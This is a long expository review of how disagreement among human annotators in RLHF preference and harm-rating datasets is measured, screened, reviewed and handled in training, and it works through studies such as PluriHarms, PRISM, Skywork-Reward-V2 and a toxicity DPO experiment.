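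In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to a child, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The study did not find that race, income, sexual orientation or the importance of religion predicted ratings on its own.

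Two groups of equal size whose averages differed by 0.3 standard deviations would also explain 2.3% of the variation. A random rating from the group with the higher average would exceed a random rating from the other group only about 59% of the time.

Li and colleagues point out that the traits' share was bound to look small, because most of the variation comes from differences between prompts. But even setting aside the 27.3%, traits and their combinations account for only about 9% of the rest (6.9/72.7). The remainder could come from personal convictions that no questionnaire measured, annotators' mistakes, or differences between prompts that the model didn't account for. A developer who balances a crowd by age, gender and race therefore can't assume that its opinions are balanced. Grouping annotators by background, as NUTMEG does, would leave most of the disagreement in PluriHarms unexplained.

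Evidence about nationality is harder to extract. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) presents ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, with a detailed profile of each person. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), they rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that hid the underlying 1–100 score, and they came from 75 countries. Two samples of 300 people match the UK and US populations respectively on age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves at most 900 people for the other 73 countries, or about 12 per country on average.

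Participants in PRISM also wrote their own prompts. If people in one country asked mostly about politics and people in another mostly about cooking, their ratings could differ even if they had the same preferences. The gap between two countries' average ratings is therefore a poor estimate of how differently their people would judge the same answer, and the dataset is better suited to studying individuals.

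### What a forced choice leaves out

When annotators must pick between two answers, the comparison records a winner even if they would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each answer as acceptable or not and give a short reason. The prompts covered local subjects such as language, religion and work, and each had three answers written by different language models. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts.

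Participants in Chua and colleagues' study accepted 625 of 963 answers (65%), and accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers won a majority. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up "hidden consensus", because a developer who keeps only the most accepted answer loses them. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three participants accepted some pragmatic advice, and two of the three also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations. Across the study, keeping only the most accepted answer to each prompt would discard 54% of acceptances.

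The 79% figure follows almost entirely from participants' general willingness to accept answers. If they had accepted each answer at random with a probability of 65%, two or more answers would still have won a majority on about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence that participants had thought about their choices, though the paper presents only a few examples.

The researchers wanted one answer to agree, one to disagree and one to balance the two positions, but on sensitive prompts the models' replies sometimes converged on cautious or hedged positions. A person could therefore accept all three without having especially broad values.

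Forced choices can still hurt a minority, as the grief example shows. Suppose 80 of 100 people would accept either answer but slightly prefer the secular one, while the other 20 would accept only the religious one. A forced choice produces the familiar 80/20 split, and the secular answer wins even though 20 people find it unacceptable and all 100 would accept the religious one. To detect this, a developer has to ask annotators which answers are acceptable as well as which is better.

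### Rating the same thing twice

None of these studies asked whether a person would give the same answer again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for evidence on this question in existing ratings. They start from older research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people who answered the same question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant when they have no opinion.

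A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. It can change with the wording, as when people judge a treatment differently if they read about a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. Constructed preferences can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible.

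Researchers searched PRISM and PluriHarms for similar prompts that the same person had rated, using software that scores how close two texts are in meaning. They required a similarity of 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They counted two ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. People were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

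In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the two answers differed at least slightly, so the annotator may have had a reason to score them differently. The answers were identical in the other 65 pairs, and only 44 of those also came from the same model.

The PRISM rate also depends on which pairs the researchers count. In a wider pool of 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold, it was 55%. Participants rated up to four models' answers to each opening prompt, so a single prompt can produce six pairs with identical prompt wording. If the wider pool consists largely of such pairs, the 55% mostly measures how often people preferred one model's answer to another's.

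The PluriHarms figure is based on only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for instance because it targeted younger children, so people should have rated it higher. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the percentages and definitions in the paper's appendix.

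| Prompt pairs | Comparisons | Ratings within 15 points | Wider gap, in the expected direction | Wider gap, unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equivalent pairs | 281 | 199 | Not applicable | 82 |
| Four pairs with a real difference | 392 | 255 | 106 | 31 |
| All seven | 673 | 454 | 106 | 113 |

(The total of 240 presumably also includes gaps of exactly 15 points.) In nearly half of the supposedly inconsistent cases, people rated the worse prompt as clearly worse. The unexpected gaps make up about 17% of comparisons, and Ghafouri and colleagues classify 11.6% as strongly inconsistent.

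In one of the remaining cases, a person rated the harm of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. But across all annotators, the first wording averaged 15 points higher, which suggests that many people saw a difference between prompts the researchers considered equivalent. One researcher alone judged which prompts were equivalent, which the paper lists as a limitation.

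The 44 exact repeats in PRISM come closest to a proper test of whether people rate the same reply consistently. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, 14 to constructed preferences, four to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

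Most of the cases the researchers classified as non-attitudes involved greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, and the rest involved factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. This contrast partly results from their method, because they considered the type of content when classifying each case. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how often people lack an opinion.

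Even an exact repeat may not be a fair retest. The researchers matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the conversation, and the same reply can suit one conversation but not another. After the opening turn, PRISM participants also rated two answers from one model at every turn, so some repeats may be identical answers from the same turn rather than an answer the person saw on separate occasions.

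### How a consistency filter shifts harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether less consistent annotators give different ratings. They used another measure of consistency, based on the themes of the PluriHarms prompts, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings. A low ratio means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The half of annotators with higher ratios, whom the paper treats as less consistent, rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half.

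PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so this ratio does not measure repeat consistency. Suppose one annotator rates every self-harm prompt 90, while another reads closely, rates the mild half 20 and the severe half 80, and spreads her ratings just as widely on other themes. The first annotator's ratio for self-harm is zero, which looks perfectly consistent, and the second's is about one, which looks random. Their average self-harm ratings are 90 and 50. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from people who treat a whole subject as dangerous, rather than from more careful judgement.

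To see how this affects final labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. But the appendix lists 17 flipped labels among the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half votes. The two counts add up to 18.7% of the prompts, which may explain the 18.6% figure.

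Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the variation in the ratio, so a filter based on the ratio could remove people from every group in similar proportions and still raise the average harm rating. If the people removed sincerely see less harm in these prompts, their view loses influence, and checking the remaining annotators' age, race and politics would not reveal the problem.

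The evidence that such a filter would be demographically neutral is also weak, because it comes from only 97 people. Women's ratios are an estimated 0.044 higher than men's, with a standard error of 0.024, so the true difference could be zero. But the estimated difference is about half the amount by which annotators of the same gender typically differ from their average, which is about 0.09. If the estimate were correct and ratios followed a bell curve, removing the half of annotators with the highest ratios would exclude about 59% of women and 41% of men.

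Background traits left some of the variation in the ratio unexplained. Theme accounted for about half of that remaining variation, and the individual annotator for only about a tenth. Because the ratio varies more by theme than by annotator, removing people is a crude response. A developer could instead rewrite unclear instructions or collect more labels on the least consistent themes. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting by consistency produces better reward models, and they call this an open question.

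### Missing opinions and real differences

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish whether annotators have preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They worry that methods for representing diverse views may preserve answers that don't reflect any opinion. Zhang and colleagues and Chua and colleagues both treat much disagreement as legitimate difference that data cleaning should not remove. The evidence supports each position better on some kinds of content than on others.

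The evidence that annotators sometimes lack opinions is strongest for routine exchanges. It is hard to think of a conviction that would lead someone to score the same greeting 10 and then 100, so dropping such ratings silences no minority view. On contested values, PRISM has only those four inconsistent repeats, so the claim that people often lack opinions there depends mainly on the older survey research. That research may not fully apply, because comparing two concrete answers can be easier than stating a view on an abstract policy. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this difference but expect the problem to recur when annotators judge unfamiliar or value-laden material.

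In PluriHarms, most harm judgements were reasonably stable. On the equivalent prompts, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other. But 17% were more than 30 points apart, so a developer who treated every judgement as a settled conviction would be wrong fairly often.

DICES provides better evidence of real differences, because people without opinions would have no reason to answer differently by ethnicity. The lynching example is hard to explain as indifference. But these group differences account for only part of the disagreement, and DICES has no repeated ratings to help estimate how much of the rest is noise. MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which also lack repeated ratings, show that annotators had plausible reasons to disagree but not how often those reasons determined their choices.

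The Malaysian study complicates the argument because an annotator's choices can change while her opinion stays the same. Someone who finds both answers about grief acceptable might choose A today and B tomorrow. A consistency check would correctly show that she has no firm preference, but a developer who then removed her labels would also lose her consistent view that both are fine. An "either is fine" option would preserve that view.

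Repeating items also can't identify annotators who interpret "helpful" differently but consistently. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators and testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups.

For routine projects, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at a 5% rate requires each person to label 300 to 400 items. Even then, individual scores are imprecise. A person who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run will typically score from 71% to 89% on 20 repeats. If 40 annotators each repeat 20 comparisons on one subject, their combined rate is accurate to within about three percentage points. Repeats on this scale are therefore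 much more useful for estimating how noisy the labels on a subject are than for identifying which annotators to remove.

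## Human review: screening annotators and settling disputed labels

A human reviewer can ask one annotator why she preferred the religious answer about grief, which repeated items can't reveal. But she must first pass the screening that decides who can label.

### Screening annotators before they label

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened applicants by having them flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then comparing the results with the researchers' own. Applicants also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies from 1 to 7. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6. Applicants also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech, because OpenAI wanted a team with broad coverage but could not legally hire by demographic background.

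An agreement test can exclude a careful applicant whose values differ from the researchers'. Suppose the test has 20 comparisons and a strict pass mark of 15. Every applicant agrees with the researchers on 90% of ordinary comparisons, but the dissenter never agrees with them on comparisons that involve values.

| Value-laden pairs in the test | Chance of passing with the researchers' values | Chance of passing as a dissenter |
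|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 99% | 90% |
| 4 of 20 | 99% | 51% |
| 6 of 20 | 99% | 0% |

With four such pairs, dissenters who make up 20% of applicants would make up about 12% of those who pass. No later audit of the labels can detect this loss, because the people who failed contributed no labels to audit. OpenAI's cutoffs were soft, so the real effect was probably milder. The test also didn't produce a team that agreed more than usual, since the contractors OpenAI hired without it agreed with each other slightly more often.

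Screening now happens on a much larger scale. Mercor, which recruits contractors to train AI models, hired over 30,000 of them in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. An AI system conducts the first video interview, and a small percentage of applicants must share their screens. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that the industry's interview systems assess the pace and fluency of speech as well as technical knowledge, and that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants.

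Very selective screening magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose interview scores follow a bell curve, and one group averages half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because its members speak English more hesitantly. A cutoff that admits the top 50% of other applicants admits 31% of this group, while one that admits the top 2% of others admits only 0.5% of it.

Education and location narrow the pool further. Slashdot, quoting Wired, reports that "super raters", who check the output of Google's AI, needed a master's degree or a doctorate. In a Guardian article reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, workers said that the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had expanded this group from 25 people in 2023 to almost 2,000. Most were in the United States and worked in English. Such a team may be excellent at checking physics or grammar,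 but its split on the grief pair is weak evidence of how users elsewhere would divide.

### Removing contractors for using AI

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) investigated what happens after annotators are hired. Cox drew on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than 10,000 people.

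One document sets rules for contractors who review other contractors' work for signs of AI use. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the document calls unreliable, or any other AI, including Grammarly and translation tools. They should judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. They may not tell a contractor why they suspect AI use, because that would make cheating easier to hide.

The evidence about how often reviewers catch people using AI is weaker, because it comes from contractors who spoke anonymously. Two of the three said people had lost work for using AI, and one said this happens "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, said on the record that its contracts ban language models and that it immediately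 removes anyone it confirms has used one. These accounts don't show how many of the people removed had not used AI.

Reviewers look for clues such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation like frequent em dashes, and very fast work. Apart from speed, these clues appear only in written comments, so they don't help reviewers detect a click that copies a chatbot's choice. They could also lead reviewers to wrongly suspect an annotator who writes stiff, formulaic English because she learned it as a second language.

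Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies and described sabotaging the work. This person said they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer. In the longer quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, they doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. One anonymous account doesn't show how common sabotage is, but it does show why it's difficult to sort annotators into spammers and poisoners, because this person described acting as both.

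Test questions with clear answers would probably expose this contractor. If half of their choices were random and half were deliberately wrong, they would get about 25% right. Such questions can't cover the grief pair because it has no agreed worst answer.

### Appeals for annotators wrongly flagged

Mercor's statement describes confirming a violation and removing the person, but it doesn't mention an appeal. The rule against explaining suspicions has a sensible purpose, but it makes an appeal harder because an innocent annotator has no specific accusation to answer. She might be able to explain her speed or phrasing if she knew that either was the problem.

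A developer can offer a useful appeal without revealing the clues. A second reviewer could read a different sample of the annotator's work without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. The annotator could also judge ten new pairs on a shared screen and explain each choice aloud. Mercor already uses screen sharing for some applicants and requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, so it may have records that would support an honest person's account.

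Developers need to decide separately whether to remove an annotator and whether to delete her labels. A developer who deletes all of her work when removing her should restore it if she wins her appeal. If the developer upholds the removal because she used AI to write comments, some of her preference labels may still be her own. A developer could also count, by language and country, how many flags reviewers later reverse to find out whether the clues work badly for some groups.

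If annotators can't appeal a removal, their labels may be affected even when nobody is removed. An annotator who can lose her income over a pattern in her labels that nobody will describe to her has a reason to avoid standing out. She might choose the secular answer because she expects the reviewer to prefer it, and the data would then not include her own view.

### Asking annotators for their reasons

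Reviewers can learn more from an annotator's reason for a label than from the label alone. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested a way to separate errors from valid differences in labels. Annotators read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither.

Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a reason for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if none of the people who gave it still accepted their own reason for it.

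Under this rule, if three annotators reject the fourth's reason but she still stands by it, her label counts as valid variation. The researchers also tested whether software could find the same errors. Standard error-detection methods did much worse than people, and GPT-4, the best system tested, also fell short of them.

An annotator might have given as her reason on the grief pair that the user mentioned going to church. When she reread the prompt, she would see that this was wrong and withdraw the reason. If she had written that faith helps people through loss, she would probably still agree with it. The method is weak because it relies on honesty, and a poisoner can write a plausible reason and endorse it every time.

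Annotators can discuss reasons instead of judging them separately. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers deliberate over one objective and one subjective text-classification task. Discussion could make answers more accurate, but it didn't settle every case. Whether workers resolved a disagreement depended on its initial size and cause, and on the amount and quality of their discussion. In a 2019 study of sleep recordings, Schaekermann and other colleagues examined more than 4,500 cases that 36 experts had discussed. The experts' backgrounds, data quality and the clarity of the guidelines all affected whether disagreements persisted.

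These results suggest sending a dispute to discussion when new information could change someone's mind. Two annotators who disagree about whether the user mentioned a religion can reread the prompt together. If they disagree about whether an assistant should bring up faith unprompted, rereading won't help, and the quieter one may give in. A developer who keeps the labels from before and after the discussion can see how often the person who changed their mind was in the minority.

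### When experts disagree on principle

Replacing crowdworkers with experts doesn't necessarily settle disputes. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, scoring each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm. Before rating them, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and discussing practice ratings.

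Agreement was still poor. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and close to 0 when scores barely depend on the response being rated. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors, below the 0.40 threshold under which the researchers consider agreement poor. The experts differed most on responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

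The experts agreed least on how well a response explained the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and Expert C gave 163 of those a 2.

A spam filter would probably flag Expert C on this factor for giving nearly every item the same score. In an interview, Expert C explained that a response deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Hardly any responses did this. For Expert A, a response only had to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. A developer could test Expert C's explanation by checking whether the few higher scores went to responses with such a reminder.

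Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication could resolve such disputes. The experts had already trained together, and longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement. One expert would have to give up a defensible clinical position. Adjudication also assumes that a correct answer exists, and Expert B said there is "no blood test for a good response".

This argument is convincing for the dispute about reminders, but less so for the other ratings. Each expert rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The paper also describes its harm scales inconsistently. It first gives 5 as the best score on every factor, but later treats Expert C's high harm scores as evidence that Expert C saw more danger.

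The low agreement also partly reflects how strict each expert was, which matters less when people compare two answers. If Expert A scores two answers 4 and 3 while Expert C scores them 3 and 2, their scores differ but they prefer the same answer. A developer therefore can't infer from these figures how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed about preferences.

A reviewer can sometimes separate the factual part of a dispute like this from the value judgement. Both experts can check whether the response includes a reminder, and if they disagree about whether it should, the developer can record both positions. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, keeping ratings from different approaches separate, and treating strong disagreement as a sign that a case needs human oversight.

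### Letting people and models review millions of labels

No team can interview the annotators behind millions of labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, used a small amount of human review to guide much more automatic review, and kept 26 million pairs.

In the first stage, language models described each pair, including how objective and how controversial it was, and wrote a guideline for judging it. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the researchers, then verified selected pairs. They could use search engines and language models but had to make the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified pairs as examples, and the team trained a reward model on these labels. The team repeated the process eight times, each time looking for new pairs like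 the ones the reward model got wrong.

The second stage used no human reviewers. The team kept a pair if the reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 50%, and used language models to judge the rest. A second filter required the recorded label to match the judgment of a "gold" reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, and that of either the first reward model or the language models. The team also tried adding the discarded pairs to the training data with their labels flipped.

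If the reward models had correctly learned the 80/20 split on the grief pair, the first filter would keep all 80 secular labels and send all 20 religious ones for review. The gold reward model would then reject all 20. After those were flipped, all 100 labels would favour the secular answer.

The harm to minority annotators was probably smaller than this, because people had not originally labelled any of the pairs in the second stage. The flips in that stage mostly corrected labels that other software had produced. The calculation would apply if a developer used the same procedure on human labels.

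Liu and colleagues checked the filters by showing people random samples of kept and flipped pairs. People agreed with 86% of the labels the filters had kept and with 92% of the flips. When two older reward models did the filtering together, agreement was 71% for kept labels and 60% for flips. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs people checked.

This is good evidence that the human-guided models corrected many bad labels, but approving a flip doesn't show that the original label was a mistake. If the filter flipped the 20 sincere religious labels and randomly chosen people reviewed the result, 80% would approve. The 92% could mean that nearly all the flipped labels were errors, or that many expressed minority views. To tell which, the team would have to get several people to check each flip and report how their votes split.

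In another test, Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-verified pairs in several ways and counted how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

| Who relabelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

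The last row shows how well models can imitate the team that verified the examples. Imitating the team is valuable when its members have checked facts or run code. On subjective pairs, it may only reproduce the taste of fewer than 20 people.

Reviewers improved the reward model more when they had better evidence. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their review raised the model's average benchmark score from 71.0 to 71.4. The score reached 72.1 when they also had the descriptions and guidelines, and 74.2 after adding search engines and other tools. On questions of value, however, the guidelines could settle a dispute before a reviewer reads the answers, for example if a language model wrote that a good reply to a grieving user "should not assume any faith".

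Liu and colleagues prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those where an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better. They acknowledge that some preferences have no universal answer, and question whether one reward model can capture them. Their pipeline is therefore much better suited to correcting factual errors than to deciding which dissenting opinions to keep.

### When AI reviewers agree with each other

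Liu and colleagues combined the verdicts of several language models to reduce the bias of any single model. This works only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often AI judges choose the wrong answer on the same pairs.

Their main group had ten judges, which were five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. They converted this into an effective number of independent judges with the formula

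n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For ten judges it gives about 3.5.

Stronger models were more accurate but shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on a general benchmark, with an error correlation of 0.56. On safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60, so the three judges were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 68% of those pairs, no better than the average single judge. Judges from different companies shared errors about as often as judges from the same one, so mixing companies didn't help much.

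Suppose three judges are each wrong 29% of the time, and all three reject an annotator's label. If their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 6% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, it is wrong about 23% of the time in a simple model where some response pairs are harder for every judge. A developer who assumed independence would then underestimate the risk of discarding a good label by nearly a factor of four.

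In this study, an "error" is any judgment that differs from the dataset's reference label. If a reference label is itself wrong or reflects only one side of a dispute, judges who all choose the other answer appear to make the same mistake. That could explain part of the high correlation among the most accurate judges, who make few other errors. Randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels barely changed the result for the ten open judges, but this doesn't rule out the problem for the stronger judges.

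Contractors who secretly let chatbots choose for them cause the same problem. Three such contractors, each using a different company's model, would often agree with one another, earn high reliability scores, and outvote an annotator who had read both answers.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the mistakes that judges share. They also found that mixing strong and weaker models provided more independent evidence, because the two kinds shared fewer errors. For labels about values, the trusted examples, like the trusted groups described earlier, would have to include sincere minority choices.

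### Reviewing one disputed label

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels on answers to personal questions, and a filter marks 2,000 of them as suspect. One of the suspect labels is from an annotator who preferred the religious answer about grief. The following procedure combines the methods above, though nobody has tested the full procedure on preference data.

The reviewer first sees the prompt, the instructions, the two answers in the order the annotator saw them, and the annotator's choice. The reviewer doesn't see how other people voted, the reward model's score, or who the annotator is. The reviewer starts by asking whether a careful person following these instructions could have made the same choice. Here a careful person could have, since the user mentioned a loss and gave no sign of wanting or not wanting to hear about faith.

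A few days later, the annotator receives the pair again, with the sides swapped, among other items. The next step depends on her reply, in which she picks the better answer, marks whether each one is acceptable, and writes a sentence explaining why. She gets the same request for some pairs on which she agreed with the majority, so she can't infer from it that anyone suspects her.

| What the annotator does | What the reviewer records | What happens to the label |
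|---|---|---|
| Picks the religious answer again and writes that faith helped her through a loss | Sincere preference | It stays at full weight |
| Picks the secular answer and says she misclicked | Slip | The reviewer corrects it and keeps the original on file |
| Writes that the user mentioned going to church | Misreading | She rereads the prompt and chooses again |
| Explains that she followed an earlier version of the instructions | Change of instructions | The developer checks other labels from the same period |
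| Finds both answers acceptable and has no firm favourite | Weak preference | It becomes a tie |
| Gives an unclear reason or doesn't reply | Unknown cause | It stays |
| Gives a reason that matches several other accounts word for word | Possible coordination | It waits while the developer checks the accounts |

The rule for unknown causes depends on which mistake is worse. On a question of value, keeping one careless label does little harm, but routinely removing unexplained dissent could erase the views of a group that is bad at writing explanations. For a pair about code, the reviewer could run the code and wouldn't need the annotator's reason.

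If the reviewer still wants to remove the label, a second reviewer judges the case without seeing the first verdict, and the annotator can respond before the decision is final. At least one reviewer should understand the subject from the annotator's perspective. Otherwise, two secular reviewers might both find the religious answer intrusive and take their agreement as confirmation that the label should be removed.

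The extra work is affordable for a project of this size. Liu and colleagues estimate that each human judgement of a pair cost them $0.10 to $0.70, so one review of 2,000 labels would cost $200 to $1,400. Asking the annotators again would add a similar amount.

Part of that budget should go to labels that nobody disputes. In the earlier example where everyone makes a mistake 10% of the time, an 80/20 split of views produces 74 secular labels and 26 religious ones. Eight of the religious labels and two of the secular ones are mistakes. A flawless reviewer who checks only the religious labels corrects the eight and leaves a split of 82 to 18. To restore the 80/20 split, the reviewer also has to find the two secular labels that religious annotators chose by mistake.

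## What happens to models trained with disagreement kept or removed

After a reviewer corrects every mistaken label on the grief pair, a real 80/20 split among annotators remains. The developer can keep all the labels, merge them into one, or give the whole pair less weight. To find out which choice produces a better model, researchers have to train several models on the same ratings and change only how they handle disagreement, which few have done.

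### Five treatments of the same ratings

The most direct comparison comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Each person read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender and rated them on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, giving 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. Some responses were very offensive because they came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed on roughly 85% of the responses.

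The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models with DPO. The models were "uncensored" versions with few safeguards and 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. The table shows how far the average score fell after training.

| Treatment of the ratings | Ratings left per response | Fall in toxicity score |
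|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About 3 | 0.242 |
| Average them and round | 1 | 0.229 |
| Take a majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1 | 0.158 |
| Pick one person's rating at random | 1 | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous responses | 1, for about 15% of responses | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242/0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting weakens training by suppressing minority perspectives.

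Each condition used the same seven models, training method, rating scale and judge, but a different amount of data. The full version had 5,475 toxicity ratings, majority voting left 1,761, and the unanimity rule left roughly 260. A shortage of data could explain much of the unanimity rule's poor result.

Random selection helps separate the effect of dissent from the effect of quantity. If a fifth of the raters hold a view, about a fifth of randomly selected ratings will reflect it, as in the full data. Random selection still did slightly worse than majority voting, which shrinks minority views. Because random selection differs from the full version mainly in having a third as many ratings, much of the 53% advantage may come from having more data.

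Majority voting also sometimes worked like random selection. When three people choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", no rating has a majority, and breaking the tie at random is the same as picking one person's rating at random.

The result for averaging is better evidence for taking dissenters into account. Averaging leaves one rating per response, as majority voting does, but it reduced toxicity about 45% more. If two people strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, majority voting ignores the third rating, while the rounded average moves one step towards it. But averaging also dilutes careless ratings, so it could have helped even if all disagreement were error. The experiment can't show which effect mattered more, because nobody rated the same response twice.

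The measure also favours one kind of dissenter. Suppose four people find a joke harmless and a fifth finds it toxic. Keeping the fifth rating pushes the model away from such jokes, which counts as success. If four find it toxic and one finds it harmless, keeping the dissenting rating counts against the method, although the view is just as much a minority one. A lower toxicity score shows that the extra ratings pushed the models in a direction GPT-4o-mini approves of. It doesn't show that the models represent the raters better. (Two experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores about 85% of the time, but they checked only 50 responses.)

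In a separate experiment, the judge scored models trained only on White participants' ratings 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than models trained only on Black participants' ratings. But Black participants had found the original responses more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the two groups seem to apply different standards, and the judge applies its own. The researchers didn't ask either group to rate the trained models.

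Ali and colleagues had already removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing in under five minutes or giving suspiciously uniform ratings, so "every rating" did not include theirs. The result therefore supports screening out careless annotators first, then keeping the disagreement that remains. As with DICES, the uniformity check could still have removed a few sincere people.

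Training on all the ratings had no consistent effect on general knowledge. On 1,000 questions from a standard test, four of the seven models scored higher when trained on all the ratings than when trained on majority votes, and three scored lower.

### Several reward models in the crowd's proportions

Even when every label is kept, a minority view can disappear from the model's answers, because strong optimization can turn the majority's modest lead into near certainty. Halpern and colleagues propose a set of weighted reward models meant to prevent this.

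They call such a set pairwise calibrated if its split on each pair matches the annotators' split. The calibration error is the average of

(share of models preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

Two reward models are enough to bring the error on the grief pair to zero. One has a weight of 0.8 and scores the secular answer higher, and the other has a weight of 0.2 and scores the religious answer higher. A single reward model that always scores the majority's answer higher has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04.

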